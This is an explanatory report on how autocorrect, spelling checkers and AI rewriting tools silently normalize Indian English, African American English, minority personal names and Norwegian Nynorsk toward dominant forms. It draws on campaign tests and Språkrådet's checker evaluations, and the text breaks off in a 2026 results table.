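# How AI writing assistants push speakers of smaller languages and dialects toward dominant norms

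## How writing tools change text, and whose norms they follow

AI writing assistants are programs that correct, complete or rewrite what a person types. They include autocorrect on a phone keyboard, the spelling and grammar checker in a word processor, the suggested text in an email, and chatbots that polish a draft. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models edit personal stories, describes such tools as a routine part of everyday writing. All of them depend on some record of what ordinary text looks like, which contains far more of some languages and dialects than of others. A person who writes in a smaller language, a dialect or a mixture of two languages may therefore see a correct word marked as a mistake, or may not notice that the software has replaced it.

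When writing tools change text, they usually replace it with the dominant norm, meaning the spelling, grammar and phrasing of whichever form of the language has the most users, texts or prestige in a given setting. The number of speakers alone does not determine which form is dominant. India has the second-largest English-speaking population in the world, yet software built around American or British text still treats a good deal of everyday Indian English as unusual. Silent normalization occurs when a tool changes a valid form into the dominant one and the writer neither asked for the change nor learns of it.

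### One message, four tools

Suppose an employee in Pune writes to a manager: "Respected Sir, the client wants to prepone the review to Tuesday. Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest." To prepone is to move something earlier, to do the needful is to do what the situation requires, and to revert is to reply. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) describes the closing request as common in Indian professional English.

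Autocorrect acts while the employee is still typing. On an iPhone, it checks each word against the keyboard's dictionary and replaces apparent misspellings, and it is on by default, according to Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text*. If the dictionary lacks "prepone", the phone might substitute "prepare", and the manager would read that the client wants to prepare the review. Since iOS 17, released in 2023, the iPhone has temporarily underlined each corrected word, and the writer can tap the word to change it again. This takes a second or two, but the writer has to notice the underline before it disappears. Once the email is sent, the manager can't tell that the employee typed a different word.

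A checker marks text without changing it. Microsoft's *Check grammar, spelling, and more in Word* describes red, blue and purple underlines that appear even when the writer has not opened the checking panel. The wording changes only if the writer picks a suggestion. The writer can also skip the instance or tell the program to stop checking for that kind of issue. This is the most open of the four tools because the writer sees the original word, the objection and the proposed replacement before anything changes. It still puts some pressure on the writer. Microsoft says the red line means a word is "likely misspelled", although the word may only be missing from a list. An employee who is unsure of their English could reasonably trust the software over their own spelling.

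An inline suggestion proposes how to continue a text. After "Kindly", an email program might offer "let me know if you have any questions", which the writer can accept or ignore by typing on. Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* says that the feature is on by default and that the Tab key accepts a suggestion. A writer who would have continued with "do the needful" but accepts the suggestion never writes that phrase, so there is no earlier wording to restore.

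Rewriting tools can change a whole message at once. Gmail's "Help me write" accepts instructions such as "Make it more professional", and Google lists ready-made options to formalize, shorten or add friendliness. In an example from Navneet and colleagues, a language model rewrites the request in the Pune email as "Please complete the task & respond promptly." The new version keeps the task and the urgency but drops "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back", and so loses a way of showing respect to someone higher in the hierarchy.

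Gmail has undo and redo buttons for moving between drafts, so users can easily recover the old text as a whole, but finding out what changed within it is harder. Apple's Writing Tools for the Mac have two modes that illustrate the difference. According to Apple, Proofread marks every change with a glowing line and lets the user open an explanation of each one. Rewrite replaces the old text with a new version and provides buttons to switch between the two or revert. A user who wants to keep the rewritten email but restore "Kindly" has to compare the versions by eye.

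### What makes a change silent

A rewrite that takes one click to reverse can still normalize text silently, because the writer has to notice a loss before wanting to reverse it. Navneet and colleagues plausibly argue that people miss the loss because they asked for help and the meaning survived. The employee who rereads the email finds the same request in smoother form and has little reason to look further.

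Consent is also hard to determine. The employee asked for a more professional message, but that request was about tone. It does not settle whether the message should stop being Indian English, which has professional forms of its own. Autocorrect users do not request any particular change and have only left a default setting on. Inline suggestions are a borderline case under the definition because they change no existing word. To detect their effect, researchers have to compare what people write with and without them. A checker's underline is not silent, but it can still be a false correction if it marks a form that is valid in the variety the writer is using.

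### Varieties, dialects, standards and mixed messages

*Variety* is the neutral term for any distinct form of a language, such as Indian English, which has the word "prepone". A dialect is a variety that belongs to a region or a social group. *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* (Rickford, 1997) states that dialects develop when geographic or social barriers separate people. In African American English (AAE), a variety spoken mainly by Black Americans, "he be runnin" means that he is usually running. A written standard is the set of spellings and grammatical forms that schools teach and publishers print. Norwegian has two official written standards, Bokmål, which most Norwegians use, and Nynorsk. "I don't know" is "Jeg vet ikke" in Bokmål and "Eg veit ikkje" in Nynorsk.

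Code-switching means using two or more languages or varieties within one message or conversation. "Meeting ke baad call karna", which asks someone to call after the meeting, uses the English words "meeting" and "call" in a Hindi sentence. Borrowed phrasing, by contrast, can consist entirely of English words. *Please do the needful* (The Week, 2018) quotes "stop eating my brain", a word-for-word translation of a Hindi complaint. Language-detection software would easily identify the phrase as English, but a style checker might flag it.

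Whether a variety is called a language or a dialect depends more on politics than on grammar. Swedish and Norwegian are called separate languages although their speakers can generally understand each other, while speakers of different Chinese "dialects" often cannot. The *Linguistics Society of America (LSA) Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) uses this comparison to argue that the label matters less than recognizing that the variety is systematic. The resolution responded to a public dispute over the decision of a school board in Oakland, California, to take African American English (AAE, then widely known as Ebonics) into account when teaching Standard English. Much of the public regarded AAE as careless English, but the resolution called it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

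Rickford, a linguist who took part in that vote, gives an example of the rules. AAE speakers may drop the last consonant of "test" and "hand" but not of "pant", whereas someone who was merely being careless would drop all three. The rule allows the deletion only when the final two consonants are both voiceless, like "s" and "t", or both voiced (made with the vocal cords vibrating), like "n" and "d". "Pant" ends in one of each, so the "t" stays.

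AAE grammar also marks distinctions that Standard English grammar lacks. "He runnin" describes what he is doing now, while "he be runnin" describes a habit, for which Standard English needs an extra word such as "usually". A tool that changes "he be runnin" to "he is running" therefore changes the meaning. Outsiders can easily miss such distinctions. Rickford once asked 25 Black and 25 white Americans whether "She bin married", with the stress on "bin", meant that the woman was still married. It does, as 23 of the Black respondents understood, but only eight of the white respondents did. According to a commentary from UC Santa Cruz, there is no more reason to call AAE bad Standard English than to call the speech of the western United States bad eastern speech.

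People who grew up with another variety can still benefit from acquiring the standard, as the Linguistic Society's resolution itself says. Rickford's argument is about how they acquire it. His example is a course at Aurora University, near Chicago, that openly contrasted AAE with Standard English. After eleven weeks, the students' use of AAE features in their Standard English writing had fallen by 59 percent, while in a comparison group taught conventionally it had risen by 8.5 percent. One course is thin evidence, but if the contrast explains the result, a tool that replaces a writer's forms without pointing out the changes gives the writer no chance to learn from them.

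### Errors and variants

A writing tool can't catch mistakes if it leaves every unusual form alone. It needs to distinguish errors, which the writer would agree are mistakes, from variants, which the writer intended. An employee in Pune who types "recieve" would welcome a correction, but "prepone", meaning to move something to an earlier time, is a variant. According to Merriam-Webster's *Prepone*, the word appears in official and professional writing in India and is not slang.

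Linguists who study the newer Englishes have tried to draw the same line without asking each writer. *Norms and varieties of English and TESOL teacher agency* (Hamid, Zhu and Baldauf, 2014) reviews several attempts. Braj Kachru separated "mistakes" from "deviations", which arise as people use English in new settings and are systematic within a variety. Ayo Bamgbose proposed five tests: how many people use the form, how widely it has spread, whether influential people or media use it, whether reference works have recorded it, and whether people accept it. Van Rooy's *A principled distinction between error and conventionalized innovation in African Englishes* uses just two tests, grammatical stability and acceptability.

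"Prepone" does well on most of Bamgbose's tests but is weak on codification, its record in reference works. More than a century after the word's first known modern use, Merriam-Webster discussed it in a series on words that had not yet met its criteria for entry. This weakness is a problem in software because a word list reflects only this test and not the other four. Hamid and colleagues point out that codification is slow and that most features of the newer national Englishes are still partway through it.

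Human judges do not agree on errors either. Hamid and colleagues gave seven examples of second-language English to 17 English teachers from nine countries and territories, who were taking a postgraduate class at an Australian university. The teachers marked each example as an error or not, or said they were unsure, and they were not unanimous on any of them. All 17 understood "a research", but five called it an error, six said it was not and six were unsure. Even the most widely rejected example, a noun that the writer had treated as countable, had only 13 votes against it. The teachers were more lenient toward new words than toward new grammar. This was a small classroom exercise, so the proportions would not carry over to teachers in general, but it shows that the form alone does little to settle whether something is an error.

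The same phrase can be a feature of one writer's variety of English and a mistake for another writer. Navneet and colleagues count "discuss about" among the grammatical markers of the newer Englishes, where a marker is a word, phrase or construction typical of one variety. A student in Berlin who is preparing for a British exam may also write "discuss about", but would probably want a checker to correct it. Software therefore has to infer which variety the writer is aiming for, or ask. Asking is not always reliable, because a person whose teachers always marked a local form as wrong may agree that it is an error.

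### Why common forms win

A writing tool can work against Indian English even if its designers don't dislike it. The simplest spelling checkers, as Macmillan's *Spell checkers* explains, flag any word missing from their dictionaries, so they may suggest "Brian" for "briam", a vegetable dish. Dictionaries depend on the texts their editors can find. An editor at the Oxford English Dictionary told The Week that British quotations dominated when work on it began in 1857, and that evidence for Indian usages is still sometimes hard to come by, although its editors now look for it. Statistical tools learn from large collections of text and rank candidates partly by how often they occur. In the explainer *Autocorrect and Beyond*, Tang, a student of computational linguistics, writes that a rare name or dialect word starts with a low probability, so a keyboard may replace it with a more common word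 that roughly fits the same taps. Predictive text uses the same kind of model to choose the next word. Chatbots are also trained, through preference tuning, toward answers that people, or models imitating people, rate higher.

A form can also lose its place in the dominant norm without changing. "Do the needful" is now known as a typical Indian English phrase, but the Oxford dictionary's quotations for "needful" in this sense, which the blog Language Hat reproduces, begin in 1681 with an English letter-writer and run to 1992. Oxford's editors still class the phrase as current, but one of the blog's readers could imagine hearing it in British English only as a joke or an imitation.

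Settings can counteract some of this. Grammarly lets users choose American, British, Canadian, Australian or Indian English. The Indian option should spare the Pune employee some false corrections, but a writer in Lagos or Singapore has no option for their local English. Word detects the language of a passage if the user has set up several languages; otherwise the user has to select the text and choose its language by hand. Gmail's Smart Compose can personalize its inline suggestions to a user's habits, but it covers only English, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, and "Help me write" matches a writer's style only in English drafts.

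Writing tools can push people from a small language toward a large one, as when an English keyboard rewrites a Welsh name. They can also push people from a dialect toward the standard language, as when a chatbot changes "he be runnin" in African American English (AAE) to "he is running", or from one written standard toward another, as when a Norwegian program steers a Nynorsk writer toward Bokmål. Each case needs a different remedy. A Welsh name may need only a dictionary entry. Nynorsk has an official spelling that a checker can follow once someone builds it in. AAE has rules but no official spelling, so a developer who wanted to support it would first have to decide what counts as correct.

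## Phone autocorrect and the names it treats as mistakes

A personal name is perhaps the clearest example of a variant, because its correct spelling is whatever its owner uses. In March 2024 a British coalition called I Am Not A Typo began a campaign against software that marks names as mistakes or changes them. It put up a billboard in London and published an open letter to large technology companies, which Shah (2024), in *I'm not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?*, lists as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Shah, a journalist who supports the campaign, has had the first name Dhruti autocorrected to Dorito.

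### The test of baby names

The campaign checked the first names given to at least three babies in England and Wales in 2021 against Microsoft's English (UK) dictionary. The software marked 5,492 of the 13,532 names, or 41 percent, as wrong, according to the Welsh newspaper Cambrian News. The marked names included seven of the 100 most common Welsh girls' names, such as Seren and Alys, and six of the top 100 boys' names, such as Osian and Harri.

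The result for Northern Ireland was almost the same. The Irish Times' *Popular Irish names deemed typos by ‘harmful’ autocorrect filters* reports that the dictionary rejected 1,430 of the 3,367 names given there in 2022, or 42 percent. It rejected 56 percent of boys' names and 36 percent of girls' names. Fiadh, Meabh, Oisin and Daithi were among those rejected. The campaign says that the rejected names are disproportionately African and Asian in origin, such as Bukayo, Liyana and Zarah.

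Rarity does not explain all of this. Parents in England and Wales named 2,328 girls Esmae between 2017 and 2021 and only 36 babies Nigel, but Microsoft's dictionary accepted Nigel and rejected Esmae. A program for office documents has good reason to recognize Nigel, since plenty of adults have that name, but that is no reason to reject Esmae. The dictionary seems to have reflected the names of an older generation.

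The 41 percent figure is a share of different names, so a name given to three babies counts as much as one given to thousands. Only 13 of the 200 most common Welsh names were rejected, which suggests that the share of children with a rejected name was well below 41 percent. The figure also comes from tests of Microsoft Word "on some devices", and Word underlines a rejected name without changing it.

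Phone keyboards go further and replace the name, including in WhatsApp, Gmail and iMessage, according to *'I Am Not A Typo'*, a report by the news agency dpa. The evidence about phones consists mostly of personal accounts, which show that phones replace names but not how often. Cathal Wogan, the campaign's spokesman, told the agency that phones generally try to change his name to "Cathedral" or "Catholic". The names of Shah's friends Helier, Szu and Amir turn into "helicopter", "zoo" and "Amie".

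### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft declined to comment to dpa in 2024, although it was already adding names to its dictionaries. Some years earlier, it had added names from the television series *Game of Thrones* without announcing it. Office Watch's *Office ‘gets’ Game of Thrones* reports that when journalists noticed, the company said it regularly added frequently used names from films, books and television. Microsoft was evidently able to add names and had to decide which ones were worth the effort.

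In a November 2024 post, *Microsoft's commitment to global inclusion in action*, Microsoft product manager Jayaraman (2024) describes working with Elimin8Hate, a campaign group that had collected Asian names that software often flags as typos. Jayaraman writes that Microsoft's spelling checker already recognized three out of four names on the list and that the company added the rest, but concedes that no dictionary can hold every name.

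The larger update followed about a year later. The campaign's own account, in Purpose Awards' *I Am Not A Typo*, dates Microsoft's agreement to December 2025. Microsoft used official baby-name statistics as a guide and added hundreds of missing names to its English dictionary. Creative Moment's *I Am Not A Typo campaign prompts Microsoft to update English (UK)* reports that Microsoft also made its software better at recognizing likely names that are not on the list, and more consistent in how it treats names across the platforms it supports. When the campaign repeated its test on the most recent names, Microsoft's apps flagged 2 percent of them.

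That is a large improvement, though 2 percent of a list as long as the original would still be about 270 names. The update covers Microsoft's applications on desktop devices but not the keyboards that Apple and Google supply with phones, where a name is most likely to be replaced without the writer noticing. Wogan told Creative Moment that many platforms and devices were still falling short. The retest also used names recently registered for babies, so it gives little information about surnames or the names of adults who immigrated.

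Irish names have a further problem because many contain a fada, the accent that marks a long vowel, as in Oisín. The Irish Times notes that the UK's Office for National Statistics leaves the accent out when it records names, so the campaign tested "Oisin". A dictionary that copied those records would contain "Oisin" but might still reject "Oisín". *It's 2024, and most software still can't handle non-English names* (The National, 2024) reports that its writer's phone accepted Declan but had trouble with Deaglán, the Irish form of his name. The article also reports that Ireland's High Court heard in February 2024 that the computer systems of Aer Lingus and the Bank of Ireland could not recognize the fada at all. Names entered in such systems lose their proper spelling before any spelling checker is involved.

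### How autocorrect chooses a word

Fingertips are wide and phone keys are small, so autocorrect has to allow for misplaced taps. It first lists the words that the taps could plausibly represent, including the letters exactly as typed. For each candidate, it estimates how likely people are to use that word at all (the word's prior probability) and how likely these particular taps would be if the user had meant that word. It multiplies the two numbers and picks the candidate with the highest product. Illumin, a magazine at the University of Southern California, writes the product as P(intended word) × P(taps | intended word), where the vertical bar means "given".

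As an invented example, suppose a user types "Seren", a girl's name and the Welsh word for star. The prior probability is 1 in 10 million for "Seren" and 1 in 100,000 for "Serene". Suppose also that a user who means "Seren" types it correctly with probability 0.95, and that a user who means "Serene" leaves off the last letter with probability 0.02.

In 10 million words of typing, people would then mean Seren once and Serene 100 times. On average, those who meant the name would type "Seren" 0.95 times, and those who meant the adjective would type it twice. The probability that the user meant Serene is therefore 2 divided by 2.95, or 0.68, so the phone changes Seren to Serene.

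Now suppose that the user has switched on Welsh, and that the phone raises the prior for Seren tenfold, to 1 in a million. The same letters would now be 4.75 times as likely to come from the name as from the adjective, which gives Seren a probability of 0.83. Raising the prior by slightly more than a factor of about 2.1 would have been enough to make Seren the likelier word, because serene starts out 100 times as common but the letters fit Seren 47.5 times as well.

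Changing "Seren" to "serene" is a reasonable guess for the average user of an English keyboard, but Seren's mother probably types her daughter's name far more often than "serene". The error comes from applying one population's word frequencies to a person from another.

A name missing from the dictionary is even more likely to be replaced. If its prior were zero, typing it perfectly would not help, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Keyboards have to give unknown words some probability so that people can type new ones, but it can be very small. "Cathedral" is a poor match for the letters in "Cathal", so it can replace the name only if the software treats the name as extremely unlikely.

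Newer keyboards can estimate a word's probability from the words before it instead of relying on a fixed frequency. According to MacRumors' *iOS 17*, Apple adopted a transformer language model for autocorrect in 2023 and said that it learns a user's preferences and word choices. After "my daughter", such a model could favour Seren over "serene" even on an English keyboard, if its training text included enough names like Seren. A phone could also be set to make a correction only when its probability is at least 0.9, say, which would have left Seren alone. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong change is compared with a missed typo.

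### Dyal-Chand's argument and the reply to it

In *Autocorrecting for Whiteness* (2021), Rashmi Dyal-Chand, a law professor at Northeastern University in Boston, argues that autocorrect "presumes whiteness", as Campaign Canada reports. She means that it consistently flags names that do not look white or Anglo and replaces them with Anglo names, such as Susan for Ayaan, or with words that are not names, such as "dash away" for DaShawn. She later joined the campaign against this behaviour.

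She describes a social and cultural harm to people of colour and others without an Anglo identity, whose names the software treats as mistakes. She also describes an economic loss, because these customers pay the same price for a device but get less convenience from it when they have to keep correcting their own names. In a passage that The National quotes, she compares them to a class of customers who bought cars with broken cruise control. Such buyers, she argues, could sue for breach of contract, breach of warranty or discrimination.

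Autocorrect also affects the person typing the name. Dyal-Chand told The Irish Times that when it changes a name in one of her emails, she feels responsible and writes again to apologize. The recipient sees only the wrong name and may think she did not care enough to get it right.

The campaign's results support the "Anglo" part of her argument better than the "whiteness" part. Osian and Oisin are Welsh and Irish names, and many children with those names are white. Microsoft's old dictionary also rejected Esmae and Ottilie, which are popular in England. It favoured long-established English names over nearly everything else. If the campaign is right about the origins of the rejected names, the rejections affected African and Asian families most, but not only them.

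The comparison with cars is weaker, because a broken cruise control fails every time, whereas autocorrect makes occasional mistakes for everybody. A court would probably want to know how much more often it fails for one group than for another, which a list of embarrassing examples can't show. Shah quotes a co-founder of People Like Us, a group that campaigns on ethnic pay gaps, who suggested that people whose names get autocorrected may also earn 16 percent less. Both things may happen to the same people, but that is no reason to think autocorrect lowers anyone's pay.

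A reasonable reply to Dyal-Chand is that a tool that accepts every rare name lets real typos through. Once a dictionary contains Harri, a writer who types it but means Harry gets no warning. The Seren example involves the same tradeoff. With the lower prior, the phone corrects two misspellings of "Serene" in every 10 million words and wrongly changes about one Seren. With the higher prior, it keeps nine or ten Serens but leaves the two misspellings uncorrected. Each setting is right more often than not for the population that matches its prior.

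The reply is a good argument against accepting every string of letters, but it hardly justifies the dictionary Microsoft had in 2024. That dictionary already accepted Nigel, a rare name for babies, and adding Esmae would have let through very few misspellings. Software can also use capital letters and the surrounding words to tell a name from a typo, which is presumably how Microsoft's software got better at recognizing unlisted names. The campaign's retest counts only the names the software still flags, so it doesn't measure how many more misspellings now go unmarked as a result of the improvement.

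### What users can fix for themselves

People can add their own names to a personal dictionary so that the software accepts them, but this doesn't always work everywhere. According to the University of Portsmouth's help page *Managing autocorrect and spellcheck in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft's apps combine an online service, separate dictionaries for each app and the typing settings in Windows. Someone who adds "Dhruti" in one app may therefore still see it underlined in another.

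A personal dictionary also protects a name only on its owner's devices. Shah first learned that autocorrect could change her name to "Dorito" from a colleague whose autocorrect had done it. Everyone who writes to her would have to add her name to their own phone's dictionary, and most have little reason to do so until autocorrect has already got it wrong.

Multilingual keyboards deal with more than one word at a time. In 2016, with iOS 10, the iPhone began letting people type in two languages on one keyboard. According to MacStories, the software detects which language they are using and adjusts its corrections and predictions as they type, though only on selected keyboards. Apple's *Use three languages in one keyboard on your iPhone with iOS 18* describes a later version that supports English and up to two Indian languages, such as Hindi and Marathi. Switching on a second language gives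 its words a realistic prior in the calculation above.

This helps most when the writer stays in one language for a while. If a Welsh speaker writes "Seren has a cold", everything but the name is English, so a keyboard that detects the language from the surrounding words might give the name no extra weight.

Autocorrect can also change single words from another language. In *Autocorrect Is Not Your Mother*, the Indonesian writer Barokka describes emailing her family that she had received her PhD. She ended the message with "hore", the Indonesian for "hurray", and found out only later that autocorrect had changed it before the email went out. The picture above the essay shows a phone turning "hore" into "horse". This is a clear case of silent normalization, although the same correction would help someone who meant "horse" and missed a letter.

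Users can add words to a keyboard, but they may not be able to see the rules it already contains. In November 2026 a researcher revealed an undisclosed list of phrases, most of them vulgar or offensive, that the iPhone keyboard will not suggest, according to *Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026) notes that Apple's support site offered no way to turn the list off.

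### Languages without a keyboard or a dictionary

If a phone doesn't support someone's language, they have to type it on a keyboard made for another, and every word then has the same problem as Seren. Until 2026, Luxembourgish was available on iPhones only through other companies' keyboards, as RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Kleng Sprooch, grousse Schrëtt* (2026) reports. Apple's German keyboard used a German dictionary, which might have changed "moien" ("hello") into the German "meinen". People who typed on it could switch autocorrect off, but then they would lose its help when they wrote in German.

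According to iClarified's *Apple Helps Preserve Cherokee Language By Adding it to iOS* (2010), Apple's devices supported about 50 languages when Cherokee arrived on the iPhone in 2010, three years after tribal officials first approached the company. ABC11's *Cherokee, Apple partner to put language on iPhones* mentions only one other Indigenous language that Apple supported, Hawaiian, which was available on Mac computers. By October 2026 the iPhone supported more than 200 languages.

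Several recently added keyboards are for small languages. A keyboard for Mvskoke, the language of the Muscogee people, came out in 2025 and joined those for Cherokee, Chickasaw and Choctaw (Danger, 2025, *Mvskoke language keyboard now available for iPhone*). The keyboards that Apple announced for iOS 27 include Basque, Galician, Guarani, Luxembourgish, Xhosa and Zulu, as well as Blackfoot, Comanche, Cree, Kiowa and Tsuut'ina. The list also includes Philippine English (Mendes, 2026, *iOS 27 brings new keyboards and typing improvements across multiple languages*), so Apple does sometimes treat a national variety of English as needing its own keyboard.

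Building such a keyboard can take years. *一部iPhone，正在拯救一门濒危语言* (2026), 华商网's Chinese summary of a Wired report, describes the steps. Every character must first be in Unicode, the international standard that gives each character a number, and adding a new set usually takes three to five years. The phone then needs a font, or it will display empty boxes. Next, the developers and the community have to agree on spelling, which some communities had never fully standardized. Some writers had been typing question marks and similar symbols for sounds such as the glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh".

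The last step is the keyboard layout. Nez Perce, a language of the north-western United States, has no capital letters, so Apple made the shift key bring up accented characters instead. Cherokee writing uses a separate character for each syllable, so when a user types a consonant, the keyboard offers the vowels that can go with it.

None of these steps produces autocorrect, which also needs a word list and an estimate of how often people use each word. Apple lists the languages it supports separately for nearly 200 features (Mendes, 2026, *iOS and iPadOS 27 expand language support for several system features*), so a language can have a keyboard without having every other typing feature. People who tried the test version of the Luxembourgish keyboard described a standard layout with extra keys for common Luxembourgish letters. A keyboard without a dictionary is still useful, and it has no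 basis for false corrections. But its users don't get the spelling help and faster typing that English speakers take for granted.

The title of AppleInsider's *Endangered indigenous languages are being saved by the iPhone* (2026) overstates what these keyboards do. Sixteen years after Cherokee reached the iPhone, the Cherokee Nation has about 1,500 active speakers, most of them over 70, and relies on immersion courses to produce new ones. A keyboard lets those learners text each other in Cherokee, which is useful, but they still need someone to teach them the language.

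Even with a dictionary for a small language, autocorrect can still mark that language's words as mistakes. The dictionary's makers have to decide which spellings to include, and if they draw mostly on one dialect or written standard, the software will mark spellings from the others as mistakes.

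## Norwegian spelling checkers and the smaller written standard

Norway is a good place to study this kind of false correction because the state decides which spellings are correct and online dictionaries list them, so anyone can check whether a word underlined by a program is really wrong. *Test av skriveprogrammer på norsk* (2026), by Språkrådet, Norway's state Language Council, reports such a check on seven products. Språkrådet had already tested the three most common writing programs in Norwegian schools twice.

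### Two standards with many correct spellings

Bokmål and Nynorsk have equal status as national written languages, and pupils in primary and lower secondary school learn both, according to Orkland municipality's guide *Education in Bokmål and Nynorsk*. Each municipality chooses one as its main written language or stays neutral. Upper secondary pupils choose their own main written language and the one used in their teaching materials, according to Udir, the national education directorate.

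Nynorsk has equal status with Bokmål but fewer users. Noregs Mållag, which campaigns for Nynorsk, says in its *Arbeidsprogram for 2026–2030* (2026) that over half a million people regard Nynorsk as their main language. It also cites a 2023 survey in which one in six Nynorsk users had received negative comments about their language in the past year. Språkrådet's *Årsrapport 2025* describes Nynorsk as under strong pressure in schools, universities and government.

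Many words have more than one correct spelling within the same standard. Språkrådet's *Ny nynorskrettskriving*, a guide to the reformed Nynorsk spelling, lists pairs such as "skule" and "skole" (school), "fyrst" and "først" (first), and "løn" and "lønn" (pay). In each pair, the second form is also the Bokmål spelling. A program that always steered Nynorsk writers toward "skole", "først" and "lønn" would introduce no mistakes, but it would make their Nynorsk look more like Bokmål.

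Bokmål also has many optional forms, and they caused trouble for software long before language models. In *Automatic proofreading for Norwegian* (1999), de Smedt and Rosén reported that two permitted variants of a word can differ in their grammar, so a program that replaces one with the other must also check the rest of the sentence. For example, if the new noun has a different gender, its article may have to change.

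### What the Education Act requires

A few years ago, many pupils had little or no help with spelling in Nynorsk. Noregs Mållag (2021) cites an early 2020 survey of primary schools with Nynorsk pupils, in which 80 percent of teachers said their school had bought Chromebooks or iPads. Neither had menus in Nynorsk. The iPad had just gained a simple Nynorsk spelling checker, but it did not work in Word. Noregs Mållag blamed this partly on how municipalities bought software. Developers knew that Nynorsk municipalities would buy a program even if it existed only in Bokmål, so a Nynorsk version was never urgent.

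Section 15-4 of Norway's Education Act, in force since 1 August 2024, was meant to change this by requiring schools to use writing programs that support both Bokmål and Nynorsk and follow official spelling. In Noregs Mållag's *Innstilling fra komite* (2023), a copy of the parliamentary committee's recommendation, members from the Labour and Centre parties describe the rule as a gain for equal treatment of the two standards. Noregs Mållag (2023) had wanted the law to say that schools may use "only" such programs. Parliament left that word out, so a school could perhaps argue that it may keep a program that doesn't meet the requirements as long as it also offers one that does.

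The duty falls on schools, not the software's makers. Under the same section, school dictionaries and word lists need Språkrådet's approval, but writing programs need no approval. Neither the Act nor its preparatory documents specify how well a program has to work.

Språkrådet reads the requirement as absolute, so that a program supports both standards only if its functions work equally well in both. To follow official spelling, the program's checker must mark every error and never mark a permitted form, however unusual. It should also reject Bokmål words in a Nynorsk text and Nynorsk words in a Bokmål text, and offer at least one correct suggestion for each error. The council defends this by comparing checkers with dictionaries. It expects publishers of school dictionaries to fix every error it finds when reviewing them, and it thinks pupils may come to rely on spelling checkers instead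 of dictionaries.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Editors can go through a dictionary word by word, but a checker has to handle sentences that nobody has written before. No program in the council's tests comes close to marking every error, so under the strict reading of the law, any school that uses one is breaking it. A court might well require less. But the strict reading is reasonable for permitted spellings, because developers can look them up in the official dictionaries.

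The council wonders whether writing programs should also need approval, since that would put more pressure on their makers. Parliament has focused instead on digital teaching resources, which are separate from spelling checkers. According to Noregs Mållag (2026), a majority in Parliament now wants stronger rules on Nynorsk in those resources.

### Planted errors and traps

For each standard, the council writes two short texts and enters them into the program. Text A is full of planted errors. One example from the tests described in Språkrådet (2025) is "Ho hadde altid ein kassett spelar i sine lommer", Nynorsk for "She always had a cassette player in her pockets". "Altid" should be "alltid", "kassett spelar" should be one word, and "sine" ("her") normally follows the noun in Nynorsk.

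Text B contains no errors, but many of its correct forms are less common than the alternatives. One Bokmål sentence, about a horse that broke into a jazz festival in Congo, reads "En dølehest brøyt seg i går inn på en jassfestival i Kongo". Most people would write "brøt" and "jazzfestival", but "brøyt" and "jassfestival" are just as correct. A good checker should flag nothing in the text.

The council then calculates three proportions. The first is the share of planted errors that the checker marked. The second is the share of those marked errors for which it offered at least one correct suggestion. The third, for text B, is the number of traps minus the number of false markings, divided by the number of traps. Some checkers also marked ordinary words that the council had not intended as traps, and these count as false markings, so a result of 45 percent means that the checker left at least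 45 percent of the traps unmarked.

Staff do all this by hand. They considered an Icelandic test that runs automatically, but it allows only one right answer per sentence, so it would penalize a checker for accepting a permitted alternative.

### June 2025

Språkrådet tested Microsoft Word, Apple Pages and Google Docs, which together have about 90 percent of the market in Norwegian schools. Text A had 36 errors in Bokmål and 37 in Nynorsk, and text B had 28 traps in Bokmål and 22 in Nynorsk. The overall score in the last column is a weighted average of the other three results.

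| Program and standard | Errors found | Markings with a correct suggestion | Traps avoided | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, Bokmål | 50% | 80% | 89% | 0.63 |
| Word, Nynorsk | 40% | 50% | 77% | 0.48 |
| Pages, Bokmål | 30% | 60% | 61% | 0.42 |
| Pages, Nynorsk | 40% | 50% | 91% | 0.50 |
| Docs, Bokmål | 60% | 70% | 82% | 0.66 |
| Docs, Nynorsk | 40% | 90% | 45% | 0.55 |

All three programs missed six out of ten errors in Nynorsk. Some of the planted errors were Bokmål words, so a checker can move a Nynorsk text toward Bokmål by letting such words through. A pupil who mixes up the two standards, as many learners of both probably do, would get no warning.

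Google Docs had the most striking result, passing more than 82 percent of the traps in Bokmål but only 45 percent in Nynorsk. It wrongly marked five words in the Bokmål text and twelve in the Nynorsk text, although the Nynorsk text had fewer traps.

Together the three programs wrongly flagged the correct Nynorsk text 19 times. In 13 of those cases, the program suggested either a Bokmål form or a more conventional Nynorsk one. The council counted these two kinds of suggestion together, so it is unclear how many were Bokmål.

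The correct Bokmål text also drew 19 false markings, and for nine of them the suggestion was a more conventional form. Because that text had more traps, the rate was slightly lower, at 23 false markings per 100 traps compared with 29 in Nynorsk, but a handful of words would close that gap.

Pages reversed the pattern, doing better in Nynorsk than in Bokmål. It produced 11 of the 19 false markings in Bokmål. It suggested a more conventional form for only a few of those 11, and the council often could not tell what had triggered them. Rare forms were evidently at risk of being wrongly marked in both standards, and the risk varied by program.

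Docs had improved in Nynorsk since Språkrådet's first round of tests around the turn of the year. It found 40 percent of the errors, up from 25 percent, and avoided 45 percent of the traps, up from 31 percent. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK had criticized the checker in late 2024, and the council had met with Google after the first round. The council says it can only speculate about whether the publicity helped. Part of the improvement may not be real, because the council had less control over the first round, in which a municipal employee ran the Docs test while council staff gave instructions and watched.

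### March 2026

Språkrådet wrote new texts for the third round, with 30 traps in each standard and, as before, 36 errors in Bokmål and 37 in Nynorsk. It added four products to the three from the earlier rounds. Docs made nine of the twelve false markings in the correct Nynorsk text, and three other products made one each.

| Product | Maker and type | False markings in Nynorsk | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
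| Word | Microsoft; web version | 0 | Offered a correct suggestion for fewer than half of its markings in Nynorsk |
| Pages | Apple; iPad app | 1 | Scored lower in Nynorsk than in Bokmål |
| Docs | Google; web version | 9 | Had the best overall score of the three big programs in both standards |
| Writer | LibreOffice; free, open-source program | 0 | Sometimes offered as many as 15 suggestions for one word |
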